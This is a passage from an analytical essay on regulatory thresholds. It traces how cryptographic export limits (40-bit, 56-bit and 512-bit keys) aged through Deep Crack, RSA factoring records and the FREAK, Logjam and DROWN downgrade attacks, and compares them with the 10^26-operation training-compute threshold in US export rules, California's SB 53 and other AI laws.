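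Wiener's chip needed a piece of the original message and its encrypted form. An eavesdropper may not have any of the original, so Deep Crack's designers gave it a way to recognise a plausible message. A search unit decrypts the first eight bytes of the intercepted text with the key it is testing, then checks whether every byte is a character that could appear in the message, such as a letter, a digit or a punctuation mark. A wrong key produces random bytes. If a quarter of all byte values count as plausible, all eight bytes will pass by chance for about one wrong key in 65,000 (4^8). When that happens, the unit decrypts and checks the next eight bytes with the same key. Only about one wrong key in 4 billion passes both checks. Over all 2^56 keys, that leaves some 17 million candidates, few enough for the PC to examine with slower, more careful tests.

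The January 1999 search allows a direct comparison of dedicated chips and general-purpose computers. If Deep Crack tested its usual 90 billion keys a second, the nearly 100,000 PCs tested the other 150 billion, or about 1.5 million each. Each of the 24 search units on a Deep Crack chip tested about 2.4 million. At these rates, the whole machine was as fast as about 60,000 average PCs.

The main reason is that much of DES consists of moving single bits to new positions. A chip made for the purpose does this through the routing of its wires, which takes no time and no extra circuitry. In Wiener's inventory of his own chip, the parts that rearrange bits have an area of zero. A PC processor handles bits in groups of 32 or more, so it needs several instructions to move one bit. Wiener called DES "poorly suited to software implementation". The workstation he used for comparison tested 20,000 keys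 a second, and his chip could test 2,500 times as many. A processor also devotes most of its circuitry to functions that a key search never uses, such as running many different programs and moving large amounts of data in and out.

These advantages depend on volume, however, and Deep Crack was poor value by the standards of earlier estimates. Blaze and colleagues had calculated that $300,000 worth of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours. EFF spent slightly less and got a machine that took 36 times as long, partly because it built only one and the money also had to cover the design work. The old cost predictions were less accurate than Dr. Dobb's Journal suggested when it called them "dead-on". According to one 1981 estimate, half a million dollars would buy a machine that could find a key every hour by 1985. In 1998, the same money would have bought two Deep Cracks, which together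 would have found a key about every two days.

The people who had called the machine impossible did worse, though. One participant in the second workshop expected it to cost $200 million in 1981 and said nobody would ever build it. If costs fell tenfold every five years, as was claimed at the same workshop, the price would be $200,000 in 1996. Deep Crack cost a little more than that in 1998 and was four or five times slower than the machine he had in mind.

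### Free export at 56 bits

The White House announced the next change on 16 September 1998, two months after Deep Crack found its key. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) put it into effect on 31 December. After a technical review, companies could sell products with keys of up to 56 bits in all but seven countries (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria), and they no longer had to promise key recovery. Mass-market programs that had already passed review at 40 bits could move to 56 bits without a second review.

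Nineteen days later, Distributed.net and EFF found the next contest key in less than a day. The government had released 56-bit encryption unconditionally eighteen months after volunteers first publicly broke a DES key, and more than five months after a single privately built machine broke one. When the earlier, conditional release took effect in 1996, nobody had publicly broken DES, but Wiener's design had been available for three years.

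The expiry of the 1996 arrangement explains the timing of the 1998 rule as well as official embarrassment over Deep Crack does. The arrangement was already due to end on 31 December 1998, and without a new rule exporters would have lost most of their permission to sell 56-bit products. Neither the 1996 rule nor the 1998 rule assesses how hard a 56-bit key is to search. The release was also not necessarily a mistake from the government's point of view. As in 1992, officials may have accepted a key length because the NSA could already search it.

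A 56-bit key still protected customers better than a 40-bit key. Deep Crack would have found a 40-bit key in about six seconds, compared with four and a half days for a DES key. The longer search greatly strengthened Netscape's argument that a shopper's card number was not worth the cost of finding the key. A bank or manufacturer that needed to keep secrets for years was more exposed, and no later rule could protect messages it had already sent. Diffie pointed out that anyone who had recorded DES-encrypted messages over the previous two decades could now read them.

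The same rule addressed that problem for some customers by removing the limit on key length. American companies' foreign subsidiaries could receive encryption of any strength in all but the seven countries, and insurers, hospitals and online shops could receive it in countries on an approved list. From then on, permission to export often depended more on who the customer was than on key length.

### The Wassenaar figures

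Other exporting countries adopted the 56-bit limit in the same month. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its 33 members met in Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998. The Government of Canada's *Notice to Exporters* says that until then the members had controlled encryption of every key length unless an exemption applied. The new text lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits.

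DES keys are exactly 56 bits long, so it mattered whether the controls started at 56 bits or just above. A German government statement, translated as *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), describes them as starting at "at least 56 bits", which would have covered DES. The controls start above 56 bits in the list itself, an extract of which was published by the Australian civil-liberties group EFA.

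The 56-bit limit relaxed the controls, but the 64-bit limit tightened them for generally available software. The largest of the old exemptions had covered all such software, whatever its key length, and several countries had used it to let their companies export strong encryption. EFA reported widespread disapproval. The Germans stressed that the Americans had failed to get any requirement for key recovery.

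A 64-bit key takes 256 times as long to search for as a 56-bit key, so Deep Crack would have needed about three years on average to find one. Wiener had calculated in 1993 that a $10 million machine could find one in under four days. The governments seem to have expected the 64-bit limit to go out of date. Taylor (1998) told a mailing list in *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries* that the limit would last two years and then be reviewed. The United States extended its mass-market treatment to longer keys in June 2002.

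### From a ceiling to a classification line

By then, key length no longer determined whether companies could export most American products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from 14 January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers everywhere except the seven countries. Exporters generally had to submit the product for a technical review first, but could export it if they heard nothing within 30 days of a complete application. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, unless the product was of a kind sold widely at retail.

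The rule kept the 56-bit threshold but changed its purpose. Many products with keys of up to 56 bits went into a lightly controlled category, entry 5A992 for hardware and 5D992 for software, and needed no licence. Products with longer keys generally stayed in the stricter entries, 5A002 and 5D002, and were exported under a licence exception that had conditions and sometimes required reports.

In the mid-2020s, entry 5A002 of the Commerce Control List still covers products that use encryption to keep data confidential if the two sides share a key "in excess of 56 bits". The cipher that replaced DES is in practically every phone, browser and payment terminal on sale, and its keys are at least 128 bits long. A 128-bit key has 2^72 times as many possible values as a 56-bit one. The 56-bit limit has therefore been useless as a measure of strength for decades, though the Commerce Department can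 apply it without believing that 57 bits is strong and 56 is weak.

The 56-bit limit now determines which part of the regulations an exporter has to read. Any product with serious encryption exceeds it, so the maker has to find out whether the product qualifies as a mass-market item, which exception covers it and whether the buyer is a foreign government. The answers determine what the exporter must do. In the terms used for AI thresholds, the key limit has changed from a ceiling into a trigger. A company had a reason to weaken its product to 56 bits in 1997, but doing so today would save only some paperwork and lose the company nearly all its customers.

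This also explains why no one has hurried to change the number, even though it is so far out of date. Raising it to 100 bits would free almost no products from the controls, because hardly any on sale have keys between 56 and 100 bits. It would also make the United States depart from the Wassenaar list, which the members revise by consensus. But keeping the old number makes the rule too broad. It once covered a few unusually strong products and now covers millions of ordinary ones, so the government has had to write exceptions for them.

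## The 512-bit public-key limit: when better algorithms move the line

The 40-bit and 56-bit limits applied to ciphers in which both sides use the same secret key. An online shop and a new customer don't yet share a key, so the customer's browser sends one, protected by public-key encryption. American export rules limited public keys too, to 512 bits. Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues (2000), in *Factorization of a 512–Bit RSA Modulus*, blame the export restrictions for the 512-bit keys that then protected about 95% of online commerce, at least outside the United States. The 512-bit limit isn't comparable to the 40-bit one, because nobody attacks a public key by trying every possible value.

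### Factoring instead of searching

In RSA, the best-known public-key system, each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which decrypts it. To make the pair, the user multiplies two large prime numbers. The product is part of the public key, and its length in bits is the key length. Anyone who can find the two primes from the product can calculate the private key.

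With the primes 3 and 11, the public key could be their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The key's owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The private exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. An eavesdropper who knows only the public key has to factor 33 to find that 20.

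In a 512-bit key, each prime is about 256 bits long, so trying primes one by one is hopeless. The best factoring methods instead look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the product. For example, the squares of 7 and 4 are 49 and 16, and both leave 16 when divided by 33. The difference between the squares is (7 − 4) × (7 + 4), or 3 × 11, which gives the factors of 33. When the product is large, nobody can find such a pair directly, so computers collect millions of partial results, called relations, and combine them to produce one. A better way of finding relations weakens every RSA key in use, even if computers get no faster.

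Adding a bit to an RSA key also adds much less security than adding a bit to a shared key, which doubles the attacker's work. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit RSA key as equivalent to a 74-bit shared key, and a 2,048-bit RSA key as equivalent to a 107-bit shared key. In that range, doubling the work takes about 36 extra bits of RSA key.

### The records from 1994 to 1999

Researchers measure progress in factoring with challenge numbers, most of them from a list that RSA's inventors published through their company in 1991. The names in this table include each number's length in decimal digits, and the efforts and sieving times come from Cavallar and colleagues.

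| Number | Length | Factored | Method | Effort in MIPS-years | Time spent collecting relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 bits | April 1994 | Quadratic sieve | 5,000 | About 270 days |
| RSA-130 | 430 bits | April 1996 | Number field sieve | 1,000 | About 120 days |
| RSA-140 | 463 bits | February 1999 | Number field sieve | 2,000 | About 30 days |
| RSA-155 | 512 bits | August 1999 | Number field sieve | 8,400 | About 110 days |

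Herman te Riele of CWI, a Dutch research institute, led the team that factored RSA-155. The team first spent about a month choosing two polynomials, the formulas whose values the computers would examine. A value is useful if it breaks up entirely into small primes, and well-chosen polynomials produce more such values. About 300 PCs and workstations in six countries then collected 130.8 million relations, which are records of these useful values. After removing duplicates and merging the rest, the team had a table with 6.7 million rows and about as many columns. A Cray supercomputer took nine and a half days to find combinations of relations that would produce squares. Each combination has about an even chance of revealing RSA-155's prime factors. The team tried four at once, and one worked after 39 hours.

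Factoring a 512-bit RSA key took only 84 times the 100 MIPS-years that Doligez had reported for finding a 40-bit key in 1995, so by this measure the RSA key was about six bits stronger than a 40-bit shared key. It was also a better target, because the factors of a shop's public key open every session that customers have set up with it, while Doligez's search opened only one session.

### Better methods and faster machines

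A count of MIPS-years measures the amount of computing, not how long it takes, so faster computers do not reduce it. RSA-130 took a fifth of the effort of RSA-129 although it is one digit longer, and that saving came from the change of method. For a number N, the work grows roughly as follows:

- quadratic sieve: exp[(ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2)]
- number field sieve: exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

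The cube root of ln N grows more slowly than the square root, so the newer method's advantage increases with the size of the number. By the first formula, RSA-155 would have taken about 108 times as much work as RSA-129, or about 540,000 MIPS-years. Cavallar and colleagues say they needed about a quarter of the work that the RSA-130 result implied, which means the number field sieve of 1996 would have taken about 34,000 MIPS-years. The change of method therefore cut the work by a factor of about 16 at this size, and later refinements, mainly better polynomials, cut it by another factor of four.

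Together, these amount to about a 64-fold gain. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it grew about twelvefold between April 1994 and August 1999. The formulas ignore smaller terms and a MIPS-year is a crude unit, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of five for hardware to have contributed as much as mathematics.

Faster hardware would eventually have made 512-bit keys breakable even without a better algorithm. In July 2026 Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs the quadratic sieve on graphics processors (GPUs), factored RSA-155, a 512-bit number, in about 700 hours of GPU time. Te Riele's team had factored it 27 years earlier with the better method.

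The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in 1999 that factoring had become easier faster than anyone anticipated. Schneier (2013), in *The Cryptopocalypse*, repeats the four reasons he gave, from the most predictable to the least: faster computers, better networks, more efficient versions of known algorithms, and fundamental advances in mathematics. Computers and networks improve year after year. Algorithms improve in fits and starts, by a factor of two here and ten there. A fundamental advance is rare but can have a huge effect. All four contributed to the 1999 result, with the better polynomials as an example of the third and the number field sieve of the fourth. (AI training thresholds are exposed to the third and fourth as well.)

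A 1991 report quoted by Cavallar and colleagues had already recommended 1,024-bit keys for keeping secrets, and said 512 bits might last out the century only for short-term authentication. Nieland (1999), in *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit Number Factorization*, says that a 512-bit number was factored much earlier than people expected when online commerce began, but given the 1991 report, it is a little strong to say that this happened faster than anyone anticipated.

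Later forecasts erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. The mathematician Richard Brent fitted a line to the records since 1970 and expected someone to factor a 768-bit number by 2010 and a 1,024-bit number by 2018. The first forecast was almost exactly right, since a team factored RSA-768 in December 2009. But the record in 2020 was only 829 bits, and according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) it took 2,700 years of processor time. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number with the number field sieve on GPUs. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the cost at about $414,000. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports an 896-bit result from the same month. Brent's 1,024-bit forecast was probably too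 early because his data covered a period in which researchers twice switched to a fundamentally better method, and they have not switched again since.

A single new attack can still remove a margin of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes one that would cut the work of attacking a 1,024-bit key from 2^80 operations to 2^65. The attack has not yet been peer reviewed. It applies only to a raw form of RSA, and only when the attacker can send billions of queries to the device that holds the key.

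Schneier was not worried in 2013, because users had always found it "trivially easy" to stay ahead by lengthening their keys. American exporters could not freely do the same until the rule of January 2000, five months after the factoring of RSA-155. Cavallar and colleagues looked forward to 768-bit and 1,024-bit keys replacing 512-bit ones.

### Export modes after the export rule

Browsers and servers adopted longer keys, but many kept the short ones as an option. At the start of a secure connection, the browser lists the combinations of algorithms it supports and the server picks one. The designers of SSL had included export combinations, with 512-bit public keys and 40-bit session keys, and its successor TLS inherited them. After 2000 some customers still had old browsers that supported nothing stronger, so software makers left the export combinations in and many operators never turned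 them off. This seemed harmless, because an up-to-date browser would not list them.

In March 2015 a group that included researchers at INRIA and Microsoft published an attack called FREAK, in which the attacker, rather than the user's browser, asks the website for a 512-bit key. The attacker needs control of a point between the user and the website, such as a public Wi-Fi router.

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption. The attacker alters the request so that it asks for export RSA.
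2. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit public key and signs it with its long-term key to prove that it is genuine.
3. The browser should reject a short key that it did not request. Because of a bug, Apple's Safari, Android's built-in browser and several others accepted it, and used it to encrypt the secret from which both sides would derive their session keys.
4. The attacker, who has factored the 512-bit key, decrypts that secret. With it the attacker can forge the closing messages that are meant to reveal tampering, and then read or change everything that follows.

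Factoring a key took hours, too long to do while a user waited for a page. But many servers created one temporary key at startup and reused it until the next restart, so an attacker could factor it once and exploit it for days or weeks. University of Michigan scans found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates, and 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted web pages, still accepted export RSA when the attack became public.

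By 2012, factoring a 512-bit key had become cheap. Alec Muffett, who had done about a fifth of the sieving for RSA-155, retells the story of Zachary Harris in *How to make a security geek feel very old*. Harris noticed that year that Google was signing its email with a 512-bit key, and at first took it for a recruiting test. He said he could factor such keys in about 72 hours with $75 worth of rented computing. By 2015, the same $75 was enough to factor one in under four hours, and the user did not need to be an expert. By 2022, a desktop PC was enough. Yurichev (2022) used one with six cores in *How to crack RSA-512 on off-the-shelf hardware in 4 days*.

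Logjam, published in May 2015, applied the same trick to Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides build a shared secret from a large public prime and a private number each. Recovering a private number means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is related to factoring and can also be attacked with the number field sieve. The attacker again changes the browser's request to an export one, and the server answers with a 512-bit prime. The server signs its answer, but the signature does not cover the choice of algorithms, so the browser accepts the small prime as the server's normal choice. The flaw was in TLS itself, so even browsers without FREAK's bug were vulnerable.

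Most of the sieve's work on a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, and servers shared primes because popular software came with the same ones. The Logjam researchers spent a week preparing for one 512-bit prime and then needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains accepted export Diffie-Hellman. Of those, 82% used the same prime, so one week's work exposed about 7% of the million. By comparison, they wrote that factoring one 512-bit RSA key takes about eight days on a single computer or three hours on 1,800 rented processor cores, according to a passage from their paper quoted in a mailing-list reply, *Some questions for a course* (2016).

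The DROWN attack, published in March 2016, exploited the 40-bit limit instead and worked against sites with 2,048-bit RSA keys. It needed only a server, perhaps a neglected mail server, that used the same RSA key and still supported SSLv2, a protocol from 1995. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, alters the encrypted secrets in them and sends the results to the old server in some 40,000 new connections. In export mode, the old server encrypts its reply with a key that has only 40 secret bits. By trying every possible key, the attacker learns whether an altered secret decrypted to something in the correct format. Each success narrows the possibilities for the original secret, until the attacker can read one of the recorded connections. The researchers did this in under eight hours for $440 and found that 33% of all servers offering encrypted web pages were vulnerable.

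These percentages count exposed servers, not people whose messages anyone read. Export law was also only one cause. The weak modes existed because of it, but software makers and operators could have removed them at any time after January 2000, and FREAK also needed a browser bug. Without the limits, though, there would have been no reason to build a deliberately weak mode into protocols meant for worldwide use. Lifting a limit changes what companies may sell, but it does not remove what is already installed. The limits of the 1990s applied to foreign customers, but fifteen years after the government dropped them, an American with a new phone could lose a password to an attacker because an American website still offered export-grade encryption.

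## The 10^26-operation threshold: what it counts and which models cross it

An AI model's developer has to calculate its training compute, and everyone else has to estimate it, whereas an encryption product's key length is listed in its specification. American rules have used a threshold of 10^26 operations since October 2023, and whether a model crosses it can depend on which operations the developer must count under the rule.

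### Six operations per weight per token

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 export rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, explains the calculation with a simple network: a single layer that connects every input to every output. If the layer has 3 inputs and 2 outputs, it has 6 connections, each with its own weight. To process one training example, the computer multiplies each input by the weights on its connections and adds up the results, which takes about 12 operations, two for each weight. It then works backwards from the error to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes twice as many. The total is about 36 operations, or six for each weight.

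A large language model has many such layers, and the same rule gives a good approximation for all of them together:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text that average a little less than an English word. Training it took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25, which agrees with Meta's own figure. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and less than two-fifths of the American one. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

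The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those count toward the computation. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion of them per token needs about as much computation per token as a dense model with 50 billion weights, so total size is a poor guide to whether a model crosses the threshold.

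A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed they actually achieve. At full speed, 10,000 A100 chips would need a year to reach 10^26 operations. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic, they would need about two and a half years. At that rate, 100,000 of NVIDIA's later H100 chips, each about three times as fast, would take about a month.

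The two methods can give different counts for the same model. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed, which can add about a third to the number of operations the chips perform. A developer whose model comes to 8 × 10^25 operations by the formula could therefore find almost 1.1 × 10^26 in its hardware records. BIS told exporters to count the operations that training requires "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", which seems to exclude the repeated calculations.

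Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists for counting training compute, but they don't think the details are critical, because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error equals only six months of growth. This reasoning works for a regulator who wants to know roughly when models will reach a threshold, but it is less useful to a company that has to decide whether a particular model needs a licence.

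### What goes into the total

Both the export rule and California's law, SB 53, count computation used after pre-training, the long main run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. BIS included any later training, such as fine-tuning, but excluded the work of collecting and preparing the data. California's definition, in the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) held by AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. The introductory recitals of the EU's AI Act similarly refer to the cumulative computation used to improve a model before its release.

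Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that the research linking compute to performance measured only pre-training, and that later training usually adds very little compute. The highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14%. They also think including later training is impractical, because many different companies fine-tune the same model and each would have to measure again.

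The second point has weakened since 2024, because developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning. Even at 14%, later training would take a model from 9 × 10^25 operations to just over 10^26. A law that ignored later training would also give developers a reason to shift work out of the main run and into the uncounted stages. The third point is a real difficulty, but California's SB 53 gets around it by requiring a "frontier developer" to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power of its own to meet the threshold. A software company that adapts somebody else's very large model therefore does not become one. The word "intend" also covers a developer that has started such a run but not finished it.

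The export rule handled the same problem with an allowance. A company could take a published model and add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of its own training without making the resulting model subject to control. A percentage-based calculation could raise this allowance. Even specialists stated the figure inconsistently. The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10^25, the control entry gives 2.5 × 10^25, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq gives 10^25.

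Synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model, makes a model's training compute harder to count. A developer could use a lot of computation to train one model, have it write textbooks and worked solutions, and then train a second model on them with relatively little. Counting only the second model's own training would miss most of the computation behind it. BIS counted the operations used to generate the data if the data was unpublished, came from a single model and accounted for more than 10% of the training operations. If the weights of the model that wrote the data were also unpublished, the developer had to add that model's training compute as well.

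Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of that training uses unpublished text from a closed model. The closed model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^24 to write the text. The total is 1.12 × 10^26, which puts the new model over the 10^26 threshold. If the older model's weights were public, only the 2 × 10^24 would be added, and the total would be 6.2 × 10^25, well below the threshold. When several closed models supplied the data, the developer added only the training compute of the largest and counted no operation twice.

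The EU's recital also includes synthetic data generation in the total. California's definition doesn't mention it and refers to the training run and later changes to the model, so it could be read as excluding synthetic data generation. On that reading, the model in the example would exceed the threshold under the BIS rule but not under California's, although both use the same number.

Developers train many small models to test ideas, and sometimes abandon a large run that goes wrong. Neither the export rule's technical notes nor California's definition mentions these discarded runs. The natural reading is that they don't count, because both texts refer to the operations that produced a particular set of weights. The European wording leaves more room to count experiments, since one that reveals a better training recipe helps improve the final model. Excluding discarded runs makes sense if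 the threshold is meant to indicate what a model can do, because a failed run contributes nothing to the model's weights. But the official total can then be well below the amount of computing the developer used to create the model.

### Federal origins and state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold in October 2023. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", meaning whole-number or decimal arithmetic. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training runs above the threshold, describe how they protected the weights from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

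A week earlier, the export rule had used the same threshold for a much heavier duty, under which a developer would need a licence to send a closed model's weights to any other country. An exception covered most transfers to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close partners, if the recipient met security conditions. For companies headquartered elsewhere, BIS would presume that a licence should be denied. The rule also covered foreign models if their developers had trained them on chips under American export control. It did not stop customers abroad from using a model over the internet.

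BIS justified this strictness on the grounds that a single stolen copy of the weights could spread around the world and nobody could recall it. That is a good reason to protect dangerous weights, but it doesn't make compute a better guide to which weights are dangerous. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to a rough proxy fits the executive order much better than the export rule. Exporters would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced the rule.

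In California, the 10^26 threshold was already in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. According to a later California Assembly analysis, he then set up an expert working group, and SB 53 was an attempt to put its recommendations into law. SB 53 keeps the threshold but requires much less of developers than the vetoed bill did. An Assembly committee analysis records that legislators narrowed SB 53 further before passing it, removing models below the compute threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also raised a second threshold, for annual revenue, from $100 million to $500 million.

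Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases a new model and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Only developers with revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and tell the state about the risks of using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

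New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same compute figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared California's measure with New York's while the latter was still a bill. The New York text set a narrower standard for harm, which had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. States with the same compute threshold can therefore still differ in which harms their laws cover.

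| Regime | Training compute | Main duties above the line | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government, describe security measures, share test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule, entry 4E091 | 10^26, closed models only | Obtain a licence before sending weights abroad | Never enforced; removed from 19 November 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each model and report serious incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also publish and follow a risk plan | In force |
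| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and incident-reporting duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |

The two federal measures that gave the 10^26 threshold its authority are gone, but state transparency laws still use it. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, omits the state laws and lists the EU's as the only one of these compute thresholds in force. That understates how widely the thresholds apply, since most of the leading American developers do business in California, one of those states.

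### Why 10^26

BIS gave two reasons for choosing this number. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, which they expected to take about 10^26 operations to train, would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

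The first reason, about enforcement, is convincing. The second is a forecast about danger, but the rule doesn't identify any ability that appears at 10^26 operations and is missing at half that number. In practice, the threshold was set just above what existing models had used. The rule states that no open-weight model was known to exceed it, and the law firm writing on Mondaq reports that BIS did not believe any model had reached it yet. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), another law firm's summary, puts the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time and concludes that no existing model would be affected.

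A threshold just above the largest existing model is practical because no company has to change what it is already doing, and the government gets a warning when somebody trains a larger one. Unlike the 40-bit limit, the 10^26 figure had a visible logic, but that logic held only until somebody trained a model above the threshold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of training runs, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and was the best-known model at the time of the executive order. The order's threshold was therefore about five times GPT-4's training compute. With fourfold growth each year, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, so the trend would have reached the threshold in the middle of 2024. By Perkins Coie's figure, training compute in January 2025 was only one doubling below the threshold, or about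 six months away at that rate.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Musk had announced in the first days of January that pre-training was complete. If Musk and Epoch are both right, a model trained with more than four times the threshold already existed when BIS published its rule. BIS may have meant only released models, or may not have known about Grok 3.

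Unlike the US, the EU meant its threshold to cover some models from the start. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. GPT-4's training had already used twice that many. The US threshold is ten times higher. Training compute growing fourfold a year takes about 20 months to rise that much.

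### From a few models to many

Many models are likely to cross the American threshold, as many have already crossed the EU's. Kumar and Manning estimate with 90% confidence that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Even the low figure is higher than the number that had passed the EU's threshold by April 2025, which was about 30.

If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year since Grok 3, the largest run of autumn 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 operations, or 40 times the threshold. A threshold that no model originally reached would then cover models trained with a fortieth as much compute as the largest.

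Whether this is over-inclusion depends on what the rule is for. If the government's experts were right that models of this size make serious attacks easier, a rule meant to prevent such attacks should cover all 148 of them. But California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted warning of risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. For that purpose, covering a model 40 times smaller than the leaders is clearly over-inclusive. The legislators expected to need revisions, and the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

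The export rule's third purpose was to keep foreign rivals from getting weights they could not get elsewhere. Restricting a closed model no longer serves that purpose once an equally good one is free to download, and BIS included an exemption tied to the best open-weight model.

The laws differ in how well they limit the problem. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of tasks, so a weather-forecasting model could pass 10^26 operations without coming under it. The export entry applied to any closed AI model above the threshold, whatever it did. In Europe, a provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. California offers no such appeal, but its revenue threshold exempts small companies from the most expensive duties.

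The revenue threshold does little to limit the number of models covered, however. A large company writes its risk plan once and revises it, but has to publish a new report, with a summary of its risk assessments, for every new or substantially modified model above the compute threshold. A company that goes from releasing one such model a year to releasing ten has to produce ten reports, even if most of the models are well behind its best. Each report may be short, because developers can use documentation they already publish with a model. The greater burden may fall on readers, who have to work out which few reports concern a model with new abilities.

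Heim and Koessler add that a threshold should rise if experience shows that the models it covers pose limited risks. The danger from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. The number of training operations measures neither, so counting the models above the threshold is not enough to determine how many deserve attention.

### A line outsiders cannot see

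All of these counts rely on estimates. OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute, so Epoch estimated the compute from indirect evidence. Grok 3 was easier to estimate because xAI had publicly discussed the size of its computing centre. Neither the developers nor Epoch appear to have published any compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026.

Estimates made with the hardware method can be very uncertain. Suppose a company is known to have 30,000 H100 chips, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second. An outsider guesses that the training run lasted two to four months and that the chips achieved 30% to 45% of their rated speed. The low guesses give about 4.7 × 10^25 operations and the high ones about 1.4 × 10^26. The whole range is plausible, and the 10^26 threshold falls in the middle of it.

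This hardly matters for the most expensive models, because a company that trains a model on several hundred thousand chips for months will exceed the threshold on any reasonable estimate. The doubtful cases are the smaller models that the same companies release alongside their best ones, and the best models of less wealthy developers. These models determine whether the total above the threshold is 20 or 60.

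The laws do little to fill the gap. The executive order would have given the government, but not the public, some of this information. The EU's Act requires providers to notify the Commission of models above its threshold, so at least one regulator should know which models those are. SB 53 requires developers to publish each new model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. Developers decide for themselves whether they have passed 10^26 operations. If a model's report is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or stayed below the threshold.

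The working group behind SB 53 warned against letting companies judge their own coverage. The law does protect employees who report violations, and it lets the state seek penalties. Confirmation from the companies that rent out computing power would only partly help, because many of the largest developers now run their own data centres. In the 1990s, a programmer with a copy of Netscape's browser could check its key length and then show publicly how long the key took to break. Nobody can examine a closed model that way, so the public may not notice when the threshold stops separating the models it was meant to separate.

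## Capability below the line: better algorithms, distillation and inference

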